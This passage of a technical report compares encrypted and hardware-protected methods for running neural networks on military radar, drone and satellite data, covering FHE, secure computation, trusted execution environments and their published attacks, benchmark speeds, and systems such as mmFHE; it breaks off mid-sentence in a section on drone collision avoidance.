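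Some MPC protocols, such as the SPDZ family, detect cheating. The machines hold shares of each value x and of a tag α·x, where α is a secret number that none of them knows. A machine that changes x by 5 would also have to change the tag by 5α, which it could do only by a lucky guess. This check requires extra computation and traffic, but it detects a server that alters the calculation, which basic FHE does not.

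### Computing inside a locked chip

Unlike homomorphic encryption, a trusted execution environment (TEE) computes on decrypted data, which the processor decrypts only where nobody else can read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide, treats full decryption as unavoidable because homomorphic encryption was not yet fast enough for large AI models.

On an ordinary cloud machine, a program called the *hypervisor* divides the hardware among customers and can read all their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of a trusted execution environment (TEE), notes that background checks and audits of cloud staff do not remove this access. In a TEE, the processor encrypts a protected program's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and checks each relevant memory access for tampering.

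The drone's owner still needs to know that the server has a real TEE and is running the right software. *Remote attestation* is meant to prove both. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The owner checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends the data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The network runs there unchanged, with its original ReLU. Attestation also guards against a malicious operator who swaps in a different network, because the swap would change the fingerprint.

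Large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover GPUs too. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU supplies its own attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, though they say Nvidia found similarly small losses.

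Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending each batch of instructions to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A small radar network might send a hundred batches per image, which would add roughly a millisecond. A TEE with a proof of security is by far the fastest method in this section, provided the hardware does keep intruders out.

### Attacks on the memory

Asad and Grunseid assumed this because they were measuring speed. Several research groups have shown that the assumption is false when an attacker has physical access to the machine.

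A server's main memory sits outside the processor, and data travels between them in encrypted form. Current server chips use *deterministic* encryption to cover large memories efficiently, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can therefore see when a value repeats and match ciphertexts to known values. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device to do this for under $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment, and extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

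With that key, they could sign a false attestation for a machine with no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer's GPU. This is worse than reading one server's memory, because an owner who checked every signature would still send the data to an unprotected machine.

A second weakness is that secure hardware can be made to accept old data as current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that makes a server's memory silently discard new data, so the processor reads the old version, which still decrypts correctly. Installing the device takes minutes, and an attacker who already controls the server can do the rest in software. The researchers interfered with protected programs on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel servers they also forged the fingerprint in an attestation. A few months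 earlier, Asad and Grunseid had listed this kind of replay among the attacks that the hardware detects.

The manufacturers don't dispute that the attacks work. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still treats physical attacks of this type as outside what the product is designed to resist. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Arm took the same position on Battering RAM, an earlier attack on older memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update, so an update would not be enough to stop the attacks.

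Other attacks need only control of the server's software, not physical access, and a TEE is supposed to withstand such attacks. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory on AMD's system and forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that extracts protected data through traces left in the processor's cache. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can also defeat attestation by diverting a connection to a compromised machine after the client has verified a genuine one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

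### Why capture changes the calculation

Declaring physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for a data centre with guards, cameras and a staff list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that these attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, which is much harder in a guarded building. An insider could still install one, as could someone with access to the memory during shipping.

A computer in a truck or an aircraft has no such protection once the enemy captures it. The captor can work on it in a laboratory for months. Cutting the power erases ordinary memory, but the attestation key is built into the chip and survives. If the captor extracts the key before the owner revokes it, they could trick a command post into sending a secret model to a fake drone. Chuang and colleagues describe two countermeasures: checking that a machine is in a secure location and accepting only approved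 processors. A drone over enemy territory fails the location check, and the approved list helps only if the owner learns of the loss quickly and removes the captured processor from it.

Better hardware may narrow the gap. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. This should hinder attacks on the chip itself, but probably not attacks on the wires between the chip and its memory.

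FHE protects the data on a captured machine as long as the secret key is stored elsewhere. Secret sharing does too, unless the enemy captures the machines that hold both shares. For equipment near the front, the choice is therefore between a TEE, which is fast but relies on its casing to keep attackers out, and FHE or secret sharing, which are slower but don't rely on the casing. A TEE is much easier to defend in a guarded building at home.

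### Scrambling the network's values

Some schemes are meant to keep data secret on an ordinary server with almost no slowdown. They rely on ReLU treating each number separately, so shuffling the inputs just shuffles the outputs in the same way. For example, ReLU turns (2, −1, 4) into (2, 0, 4). If the client first shuffles the list to (4, 2, −1), the server computes (4, 2, 0), which the client can shuffle back. The owner rearranges the weights once to match, and the server then runs the network at full speed.

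The same fact limits what such a scheme can hide. If the scrambling is linear and the server applies an unmodified ReLU, the scheme can only reorder the numbers and multiply each by a positive constant, because any other mixture would change the result. Zeros therefore stay zero, and the server can see which values are negative.

*Equivariant Encryption*, from the company Nesa, is a prominent scheme of this general kind. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it in *Encrypted Large Model Inference* by the property that decrypting the network's output on encrypted data gives the same result as running the network on the original data. They claim "complete server blindness", exact activation functions and near-zero delay. In their tests, encryption made the language model Llama 3.1-8B 9% slower when handling one request at a time and no slower with large batches. The encrypted model's confidence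 scores matched the original's to 99.999%. For a smaller model that classifies text by sentiment, the match was only 88%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that encrypted models are as accurate as unencrypted ones.

Buban and colleagues offer no proof of security. They argue that an attacker would have to find the right rearrangement of as many as 128,000 word fragments, and that there are too many possibilities to search. But a newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people can solve it by hand because some letters are more common than others. Buban and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use word frequencies and grammar in the same way, and they describe several search methods but report no results from trying them.

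Attackers have broken similar schemes that relied on the same argument. *PermLLM* (2024) combined secret sharing with shuffling to speed up the nonlinear steps. Its designers conceded that they could not prove it secure in the strictest sense, but considered the chance of guessing the right shuffle negligible. Thomas and colleagues recovered the text without guessing the shuffle. Their attacker, who has a copy of the model, tries each possible first word, keeps the one whose internal values match those already seen, and moves on to the second. A text of N words from a vocabulary of V takes at most V × N trials, rather than the Vᴺ needed to try every text. Shuffling doesn't change which values are present, so the attacker can still recognise a match. The method recovered prompts almost perfectly and defeated PermLLM and two other schemes.

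Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, attacked KV-Cloak, which protects a language model's stored working memory by mixing and shuffling its rows. A block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders, but if the attacker submits a prompt that repeats one word, all the rows are identical and shuffling them does nothing. The shuffle then changes only the position of a marker that the scheme adds to one row, which leaves 16 distinguishable results. By comparing them, the attacker can work out the secret mixing and undo it for other users' data. On 3,000 real prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every word-fragment, though not the order within each block, and KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. The attacker must be able to submit prompts under the same secrets as the victim's, so changing the secrets often would limit the damage.

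None of these results breaks Equivariant Encryption itself, and they may not carry over directly to radar, where readings don't come from a fixed vocabulary. But neighbouring radar readings tend to be similar, which could help an attacker put shuffled readings back in order. An enemy who can show the sensor a featureless scene also has an input similar to Yi and colleagues' repeated word. Until someone proves otherwise, a military user should assume that a determined server operator can read scrambled data.

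The table compares the four approaches in their basic forms.

| | Who must be trusted | Messages | Is ReLU exact? | What a malicious party can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | The holder of the secret key | One each way | Not in CKKS; yes in TFHE, for small integers | The server can return a made-up answer |
| MPC | With outside servers, at least one that won't pool its shares | At least one exchange per layer, usually more | Yes, apart from rounding | Change the result, or extract the model in some hybrids; protocols such as SPDZ detect cheating |
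| TEE | The chip's maker, and anyone who can touch the machine | An attestation exchange, then one each way | Yes | Read the data and forge attestations, given physical access or a software flaw |
| Scrambling | The server's operator | One each way | Yes, by design | Try to unscramble the data, which needs no departure from the procedure, or return a made-up answer |

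## How much accuracy and speed does encryption cost?

Under FHE, a well-designed network can lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, but even on the best hardware it takes hundreds of times longer to run. Researchers often measure both effects with ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *WHET* that one thread of an ordinary processor runs ResNet-20 in 2.3 milliseconds without encryption and 301 seconds with it. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU, takes 0.47 seconds with encryption.

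### Sources of lost accuracy

Kern and colleagues' breakdown of the errors in a CKKS network can be written as

f_CKKS(x) = f(x) + e_poly(x) + e_CKKS(x)

Here f(x) is the plaintext network's output, and the other two terms are the errors from polynomial activations and from encryption. These errors change the logits, but they change the answer only if a different logit becomes the largest. If "truck" scores 4.1 and "tank" 2.3, the errors must shift the difference between the two scores by more than 1.8 to change the answer, but if the scores are 3.2 and 3.1, a shift of just over 0.1 is enough.

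In *Pacifo*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of approximation and encryption separately. In their version of ResNet-20, the client runs the first six of the network's nine blocks in plaintext, then encrypts the result for the server to run the last three. Replacing ReLU with a quadratic in those three blocks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.31% to 92.58%, probably because of the retraining that went with the change. Accuracy stayed at 92.58% under encryption.

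The formula takes f as given, so it leaves out a third loss: the designer may have had to choose a less accurate network to make encryption practical. Li and colleagues also built a faster version in which the client runs eight blocks and the server only one. They started both versions from a public network and retrained only the server's blocks, which they wanted to keep secret. With one block to retrain instead of three, accuracy fell from 92.31% to 88.11% before any approximation or encryption. The encrypted version then scored 88.19% and its plaintext equivalent 88.14%. Comparing only those last two figures would miss the four percentage points lost in making the system faster.

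The accuracy loss can be larger with TFHE. Its lookup tables can compute activations exactly, but Njungle and Kinsy report that a leading TFHE system reached only 74.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a network designed for the scheme. The redesign and the low-precision numbers probably account for most of that loss. A military buyer should therefore compare an encrypted system with the best plaintext network available for the task.

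Approximating ReLU can also reduce accuracy considerably. Njungle and Kinsy's own encrypted ResNet-20 scored 83.8% with a low-degree polynomial in place of ReLU, and 89.8% when they temporarily switched the data to another encryption scheme that could compute ReLU more precisely. The switch increased the time per image from 1,145 to 1,697 seconds.

### Degree, depth and range

The best polynomial approximation of ReLU between −1 and 1 is off by at most 0.063 at degree two, 0.034 at degree four and 0.017 at degree eight. Doubling the degree roughly halves the error and adds at least one level.

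The error also grows in proportion to the approximation range. Over the range −50 to 50, the best quadratic is off by as much as 3.1. Getting the error back to 0.06 would take a polynomial of degree 100 or more, which needs at least seven levels per activation.

In Li and colleagues' system, each bootstrapping leaves a ciphertext with only four usable levels. The quadratic activation uses two, and the next convolution, which computes weighted sums over patches of the image, uses one. Earlier versions of ResNet-20 used activation polynomials of degree 28 or 50, which took 10 or 12 levels each. They therefore needed many more levels after each bootstrapping, which required a longer modulus chain.

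Designers can avoid high degrees by training the network to keep its internal values small. Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, found that the inputs to activation functions in deep networks often span hundreds. They added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = classification error + w × size of the largest activation inputs

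The weight w controls how hard training pushes the range down. Once the range is small enough, the next steps are to measure it for each layer on data held back from training, fit a low-degree polynomial to it and train the network a little more. This method produced polynomial versions of networks as large as the 152-layer ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and such networks could run under encryption in minutes. The measured range describes ordinary data, so an unusual input can still fall outside it.

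The choice of network matters too. Baruch and colleagues favour ConvNeXt, which uses the smoother GELU in place of ReLU and has one activation per block where ResNet has three, cutting the multiplicative depth to about a third. Many networks also have *skip connections*, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Under CKKS the server can add the two only when they are at the same level, so a shortcut can waste levels. Redesigning these shortcuts made inference up to 2.5 times faster.

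### Time for one image, and images per hour

*Latency* is the time from sending an input to getting its answer. *Throughput* is the number of answers per hour. Encrypted systems can have high throughput but very high latency.

CryptoNets, which Microsoft Research published in 2016, is the usual starting point for comparisons. It classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy on one PC, processing a batch of 4,096 images in 250 seconds. That is about 59,000 images an hour, or an average of 0.06 seconds per image. Each ciphertext had 4,096 slots, which held the same pixel from different images. Processing a single image left the other slots empty and still took 250 seconds.

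Throughput matters most for an agency searching an archive of photographs. A drone checking for a tank ahead needs low latency, and waiting to fill a batch would add delay.

Published figures often mix the average time per image with the time taken to process a single image. In *NPUFHE*, Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the CKKS encryption scheme on Huawei's Ascend 910B4, a chip designed for ordinary AI work, and reported an average of 0.02 seconds per handwritten digit over many images. Njungle and Kinsy reported 128 seconds for a single image in a similar task. The ratio between the two figures, about 6,500, therefore exaggerates the difference in speed.

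### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two of the systems in the table below run much larger models. Orion, a 2025 compiler that converts ordinary networks to CKKS, ran YOLO-v1, which finds and labels objects in a photograph. With 139 million weights and an input 448 pixels square, YOLO-v1 was far bigger than the usual test networks. THOR, also from 2025, ran BERT-base, a *transformer* language model, on a text of 128 word fragments.

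All the systems use CKKS, and all the times come from real hardware. A dash marks a missing comparable figure.

| Network | System | Hardware | Accuracy encrypted (plaintext) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Njungle and Kinsy | CPU | 99.4% (—) | 128 s |
| Small network for digits | Changke and colleagues | Ascend 910B4 | — | 0.02 s, averaged over a batch |
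| ResNet-20 | Njungle and Kinsy, polynomial ReLU | CPU | 83.8% (—) | 1,145 s |
| ResNet-20, last three blocks encrypted | Li and colleagues | CPU, 8 threads | 92.58% (92.58%) | 135 s |
| ResNet-20, last block encrypted | Li and colleagues | CPU, 8 threads | 88.19% (88.14%) | 16.9 s |
| ResNet-20 | Changke and colleagues | Ascend 910B4 | 92.21% (92.41%) | 9.87 s |
| ResNet-20 | GPU result in Kim and colleagues | Nvidia B200 | — | 0.47 s |
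| YOLO-v1, an object detector | Orion | CPU, 1 thread | — | Many hours |
| BERT-base, a transformer | THOR | One GPU | Close to plaintext | About 10 minutes |

Li and colleagues' times are short for a CPU largely because they encrypt less of the network. On the same processor, an earlier system that encrypted all nine blocks took 426.5 seconds. Li and colleagues encrypted a third of the blocks and took about a third of the time. This design suits a client that can run the other six or eight blocks itself, but a drone with that much computing power might as well run all nine.

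Memory also limits what a system can run. Changke and colleagues store half of each rotation key entry and recompute the rest when needed, because the full keys for their bootstrapping would take up 21 GiB of the Ascend's 32 GiB. Li and colleagues cite a memory-saving ResNet-20 that runs on a laptop in 15 GB. For larger, ImageNet-sized images, Kim and colleagues report that Orion creates hundreds of gigabytes of encoded weights.

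All these comparisons assume a particular security level. Most systems aim for 128 bits, meaning the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. When Li and colleagues raised their three-block version to 256 bits, the time rose from 135 to 257 seconds. Armed forces that want their data to stay secret for decades may have to accept that delay.

### What made it faster

Better packing produced some of the largest gains because it reduces the number of rotations. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), rotations account for more than half the computation in encrypted inference. Each rotation requires *key switching*, a long calculation that uses one of the client's auxiliary keys so that the original secret key can still decrypt the rotated ciphertext.

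The direct method of multiplying an encrypted list by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 1,023 rotations. It multiplies the list by the matrix's main diagonal, rotates the list by one place, multiplies it by the next diagonal and so on, adding up the results. A better method takes only 62 rotations. It makes 31 copies of the list, rotated by 1 to 31 places, and uses these and the original to compute 32 partial sums. It then rotates 31 of the sums into position. However, the server has to keep 32 large ciphertexts in memory.

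Two ResNet-20 systems from 2022 suggest how much software alone can speed up encrypted inference. The first took 10,602 seconds on 64 processor threads. Its successor, which packed the image data more tightly, took 2,271 seconds on one thread. If all 64 threads were busy throughout, the newer system used about 300 times less processor time.

Bootstrapping is the other slow operation. *Theodosian* (Choi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 73% of the running time for ResNet-20 on a GPU. This overlaps with the time spent on rotations, since bootstrapping uses many of them. Designers bootstrap less often by using low-degree activations and choosing carefully where in the network to bootstrap. In Li and colleagues' system, activations take only about 3% of a block's time, and convolutions and bootstrapping take almost all the rest.

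GPUs speed up CKKS because each operation applies the same simple arithmetic to millions of whole numbers. Choi and colleagues cut the time to bootstrap 32,768 numbers on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, from 22.1 to 12.8 milliseconds. Changke and colleagues took 0.95 seconds for a comparable job on Ascend hardware, which is built for AI. This suggests that AI hardware is not necessarily good at encryption.

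Choi and colleagues also found that GPUs now spend much of their time waiting for data. At the start of bootstrapping, one ciphertext can take up 24 MiB and one key 60 MiB, which together nearly fill the RTX 5090's 98 MB of fast on-chip memory. They estimate that further tuning could make current methods at most 1.73 times faster on this hardware. Larger gains will need new algorithms or different chips.

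### DARPA's programme and Intel's chip

In 2021 DARPA chose teams led by Duality, Galois, SRI International and Intel for DPRIVE, a programme to build chips for FHE. In the announcement, programme manager Tom Rondeau estimated that FHE was about a million times slower than plaintext computation (DARPA, 2021). He also said that a millisecond's work on a laptop would take weeks under FHE, which would make it about a billion times slower. These estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, so neither is a reliable baseline for measuring progress.

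DARPA aimed to bring FHE within a factor of ten of the speed of unencrypted computation. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) gives a more specific target of running a seven-layer network on a CIFAR-10 image in under 25 milliseconds. Duality Technologies described the final test as speeding up the training of an encrypted network, which takes much more computation than inference.

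Duality's team published its first-phase results in *TREBUCHET* (Cousins, Polyakov and colleagues, 2023), before it had a finished chip. The team emulated one processing unit of its design, which multiplied two encrypted polynomials 716 times faster than a single CPU core. It then multiplied this result by 14 units per chip and by four chips to project a speed-up of about 40,000, which assumes the work divides perfectly among all 56 units. When the team modelled a complete task, training a simple statistical classifier, it found that moving data on and off the chip could increase the running time by as much as 49%.

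Galois's spin-out Niobium announced a DPRIVE contract to pursue a 10,000-fold speed-up, which is an aim and not a result.

Intel has built Heracles, a chip it designed under DPRIVE. Techstrong IT describes it as a prototype. Intel measured it as 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon server processor at seven basic FHE operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. The chip has 48 GB of fast memory, draws up to 176 watts and sits on a liquid-cooled card inside a server. In a demonstration, an encrypted check of a voter's ballot took microseconds instead of milliseconds.

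Heracles's measured speed-up can't be compared directly with the larger one Duality's team projected, because the two have different baselines. Dividing the projected 40,000 by 24, to allow for the Xeon's 24 cores, gives about 1,700, which is within Heracles's measured range. Intel originally aimed for a speed-up of 100,000.

Intel's figures do not include the time for a neural network. A chip that performs each operation 1,000 times faster may speed up the whole network by less, because data still has to move between operations. The figures therefore do not show whether Heracles can meet the 25-millisecond target.

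Kim and colleagues have timed whole networks, but only by simulating their proposed chip, which is about the same size as Heracles. The simulated chip runs ResNet-20 in 33 milliseconds and the larger ResNet-18, on 64-pixel images, in 239 milliseconds. Across four networks, its encrypted inference takes about 5 to 32 times as long as plaintext inference on one ordinary processor thread. That is close to DARPA's factor of ten, but the chip is specialised, and plaintext inference could also use better hardware than a single thread.

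The design gets much of its speed by moving less data. One change increased the number of multiplications in bootstrapping by 16% but cut the simulated time from 1.18 to 0.92 milliseconds, because the chip spent less time waiting for memory. Whether a manufactured chip would match the simulation is unknown.

### Fast enough for what?

A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 8 metres in the 0.47 seconds that a B200 takes to classify one small image. It covers 160 metres in the 9.87 seconds that the Ascend takes, and more than 2 kilometres in the 135 seconds that Li and colleagues' three-block version takes. These times leave out the radio link, which would add delay.

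Analysing still images is the most realistic use today. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, a 32-pixel square covers about 10 metres on each side, enough to contain a truck. If an analyst has already marked a few suspicious spots, one GPU could classify them in seconds. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains 1,024 such squares, which would take one B200 about 8 minutes and one Ascend nearly 3 hours. A scene 10,000 pixels on each side would take one B200 about 13 hours, or 100 of them about 8 minutes. One B200 may therefore be enough to map an airfield overnight, but finding a mobile missile launcher quickly would take many GPUs, which would be expensive.

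Running an object detector on the whole image would be more useful than classifying small squares. A B200 runs ResNet-20 about 640 times faster than Orion does on one processor thread. A similar speed-up for YOLO-v1 would cut each hour of its running time to about six seconds, though the detector's memory needs may prevent that. YOLO-v1 is also old, and better plaintext detectors have long been available.

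Encrypted face matching would probably be too slow for identifying people at a checkpoint on ordinary processors. Changke and colleagues cite CryptoFace, an encrypted system that takes about 23 minutes to compare two face images on a large cloud server. A delay of minutes might be acceptable for summarising a short intercepted message, but BERT-base only analyses text. A model that writes the summary would have to run once for each word fragment it produced.

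Tracking is much harder. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so 14 frames would arrive while a B200 was processing the first. More GPUs could keep up with the stream, but each answer would still come about half a second late unless several GPUs could share the work on one frame. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves almost 120 metres. Tracking software can predict some of that movement, but not a sudden turn.

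Only the simulated chips approach video speed, and only for very small images. Some radar tasks may be easier, because a network that processes a short radar signal can be far smaller than ResNet-20. Onboard plaintext inference remains the safer choice for guiding an interceptor or avoiding a collision.

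## Which encrypted systems have been built for radar, drones and satellites?

Since 2024, researchers have published at least six encrypted systems for radar, drones or satellites. Three run a neural network, and the others do simpler calculations, such as checking whether two flight paths cross. The most complete is mmFHE, a civilian radar system from Ahmed and colleagues, which runs most of the radar's signal processing and the neural network that follows it on encrypted data. One version measures breathing and heart rate, and another recognises five hand gestures.

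### From an echo to a ciphertext

The radar transmits *chirps*, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance. A *Fourier transform*, which separates a signal into its component frequencies, therefore sorts the echoes by distance. It produces one complex number for each *range bin*, or slice of distance. The number's magnitude gives the strength of the echo. Its angle, or *phase*, changes with movements much smaller than a bin:

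Δφ = 4πΔd / λ

Here Δd is the movement towards or away from the radar, and λ is the wavelength. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so a chest movement of 0.1 millimetres changes the phase by about 14 degrees.

Most commercial radars do this first transform themselves, so the client receives the range bins in plaintext. Before encrypting them, the client subtracts each bin's average over the recording, which removes the unchanging echoes from walls and furniture. It then scales the values to suit CKKS. Ahmed and colleagues warn that without scaling, the encryption noise destroys the computation.

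The client encrypts the real and imaginary parts of the data separately. One frame of gesture data holds 1,536 complex numbers (3 antennas, 16 distances and 32 chirps), so an early version that gave each frame its own pair of ciphertexts left more than 90% of each ciphertext's 16,384 slots empty. Packing eight frames together cut the processing time for a three-second gesture from 36.6 to 5.76 seconds. Similar repacking cut the time for ten seconds of breathing and heartbeat data from 99.5 to 1.21 seconds.

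### What the server does instead of ordinary radar processing

The gesture version uses 11 levels and no bootstrapping.

| Step | Usual method | Encrypted method | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure speeds | Fast Fourier transform | Multiply by a fixed matrix | 1 |
| Measure energy | Sum of squares | The same | 1 |
| Remove stationary objects | Set near-zero speeds to zero | Multiply by a fixed list of zeros and ones | 1 |
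| Pick out the target | Compare with a threshold | Weight by the fourth power of the energy | 3 |
| Combine frames | Add | The same | 0 |
| Classify the gesture | Network with ReLU or similar | Three-layer network with squares | 5 |

The server finds speeds with a second Fourier transform, which compares the phase of successive chirps at each distance. The usual *fast Fourier transform* needs fewer multiplications because it works in stages, but 32 chirps would take five stages, each using a level. The server instead multiplies by a fixed matrix, which gives the same answer and uses only one level because the multiplications can run in parallel.

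Ordinary radar software often finds targets by comparing the energy at each distance and speed with the energy at neighbouring distances and speeds, and keeping the values that stand out. The server can't make comparisons, so it keeps every value and weights each one by the fourth power of its energy. A value with twice the energy of another gets 16 times the weight, so strong echoes dominate the result.

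The vital-signs version uses a similar weighting to find the person's distance. If E_r is the energy in range bin r, the estimate is

r̂ = Σ r·E_r² / Σ E_r²

Suppose bins 1 to 5 have energies of 1, 2, 8, 1 and 1. Ordinary software would choose bin 3, and the formula gives 210/71, or about 2.96. The server computes the two sums, and the client decrypts them and divides.

The server separates breathing from heartbeat with two filters, one that passes 0.1–0.6 Hz and another that passes 0.8–2.5 Hz. Each filter outputs a weighted sum of nearby samples with fixed weights, so it works under CKKS without any approximation.

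Ordinary software would then measure the phase change between samples with an arctangent, which CKKS cannot compute directly. From two successive samples, the server can calculate numbers y and x whose ratio is the tangent of the phase change. For small changes, the arctangent of y/x is roughly y/x − (y/x)³/3. Multiplying this by x³ removes the divisions and leaves

yx² − y³/3

The result now depends on the signal's strength as well as the phase change. That matters little if the strength is steady, because the heart rate depends on how often the signal rises and falls. Ahmed and colleagues note that y alone is often accurate enough for very small changes, and using it alone takes two fewer levels.

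The gesture version ends with a small, fully connected neural network whose first two layers square their results. Ahmed and colleagues trained the network in plaintext on data processed with the same substitutions, so the weights suit the approximations. The client decrypts five logits, one for each gesture, and picks the largest.

### Is the loss of accuracy negligible?

Ahmed and colleagues tested gesture recognition on 600 recordings of one person in six rooms. They held out each room in turn, training the network on the other five. The encrypted system classified 507 recordings correctly (84.5%), compared with 508 (84.7%) for the same calculation in plaintext. Accuracy varied far more between rooms, from 72% to 92% with encryption.

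A richer plaintext system scored 95.0% on the same task, and mmFHE makes about three times as many errors. Ahmed and colleagues say the gap comes from different signal processing, "not from encryption", but they also explain that they chose simpler features and a smaller network to stay within 11 levels, so encryption caused the loss indirectly. The claim of negligible loss is fair for the arithmetic but misleading for someone choosing between an encrypted radar and an ordinary one.

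Encrypting less of the processing avoids most of this loss. An earlier system, RPRS, processes the radar signal in plaintext near the sensor and encrypts only the input to the final network. When Ahmed and colleagues reproduced its method on their gesture recordings, it also scored 95.0%. This design might suit a drone that can process the signal itself but can't run a large network. RPRS took 14.09 seconds per gesture on a CPU and mmFHE took 5.76 seconds on a GPU, so these times don't show which design is faster.

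The encrypted calculation of heart and breathing rates agreed with the same calculation in plaintext to within 0.001 beats or breaths per minute. Encryption therefore barely changed the results, but Ahmed and colleagues say this agreement should not be read as clinical accuracy.

On one Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti, a desktop GPU, mmFHE took 1.21 seconds to process a 10-second window of vital signs, which is fast enough to keep up with the sensor. A 3-second gesture took 5.76 seconds, which is too slow, although two GPUs working on alternate gestures could only just keep up. The client would also need better hardware than a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer that took 5.9 seconds just to encrypt each gesture. The client would then have to send 156 megabytes per gesture, which would be difficult over a poor radio link. All these tests used stored recordings, and plaintext processing was more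 than 400 times faster.

### What would carry over to military radar

Many military radars also use chirps, Fourier transforms and fixed filters, so those parts of mmFHE should work well for them too. The weighting is harder to reuse because it assumes one dominant target. If two aircraft with equally strong echoes are 1 and 5 kilometres away, the formula reports one target at 3 kilometres, where there is nothing. A decoy could shift the estimate away from a real target in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues propose dividing the scene into a fixed grid of sectors and processing each one separately, which would help with several targets but require more computation.

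Long distances are another problem, since the people in mmFHE's recordings were no more than about a metre from the radar. Echo energy falls with the fourth power of distance. At ten times the distance, an aircraft returns 10,000 times less energy, and squaring the energy makes its weight 100 million times smaller. The client could amplify distant bins before encrypting them, but this would also amplify their noise.

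Unlike a detector with a threshold, the weighting always gives an answer, even when there is no target. If five bins contain equal amounts of noise, it gives bin 3. The method of removing stationary objects would also need to change for a drone. The ground appears to move when the radar is moving, so much of the ground's echo would remain after the subtraction and the filter for near-zero speeds.

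mmFHE also starts afresh with each window, while a military tracker has to carry information from one moment to the next. The server holds the network's weights in plaintext, so an owner with a secret model would need a different arrangement.

### Encrypted networks for drones

*Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for identifying people from the air. A customer such as a police force keeps the secret key and gives the drone's operator the public key. The drone finds faces in its video using an ordinary detector, encrypts each face and sends it to a nearby server. The server returns an encrypted identity that only the customer can read. Despite the paper's title, the encrypted network only identifies faces the drone has already detected, matching each to one of 11 known people.

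The network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, and its input is a 28×28-pixel greyscale image. It was right on 95.6% of the 432 test images in plaintext and 94.7–95.1% under encryption, depending on the activation function, a difference of two to four images. With larger encryption polynomials, the ReLU version's accuracy fell to 93.1%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap is less than 0.1%, or less than one image, which contradicts their own results.

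The photographs were taken from heights of up to 5 metres and distances of up to 17 metres, much closer than most military surveillance. Nguyen and colleagues ran the system only in simulation and did not measure its speed or energy use. The results show that a small network can classify these images accurately under CKKS, but they do not show that a drone could use it in flight.

In *Enhancing Privacy and Security of Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Aggarwal, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) attempted the harder task of steering a drone. They trained a network in a flight simulator to choose a movement based on three successive 50-by-50-pixel camera images, then converted it to CKKS. The encrypted outputs matched the plaintext ones fairly closely, with an R-squared of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match.

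The processing times for the network's seven blocks add up to about 12 days for one decision, with the third convolutional block taking more than eight. One likely reason for the slowness is the packing, which gave each row of the image its own ciphertext. Aggarwal and colleagues compared outputs for a sample of test images but did not fly the simulated drone using the encrypted outputs. In flight, each movement changes the next camera image, so small errors could build up.

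### Collision avoidance without a neural network

Checking whether two drones might collide takes much less computation than recognising what a camera sees. *Privacy-Preserving Drone Navigation Through Homomorphic Encryption for Collision Avoidance* (Luedeman, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes how rival delivery companies can check for collisions without revealing their routes. Each route is a chain of straight segments on a flat map. Two segments normally cross if the endpoints of each lie on opposite sides of the line through the other. Finding which side a point is on takes a few multiplications and additions, then a comparison with zero.

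One drone sends its route encrypted under its own key, and the other compares it with its own route. The encryption supports addition but can't multiply two hidden numbers, x and y. The second drone therefore adds random numbers to them and sends back x + a and y + b, still encrypted. The first decrypts these, multiplies them and returns the encrypted product. Since

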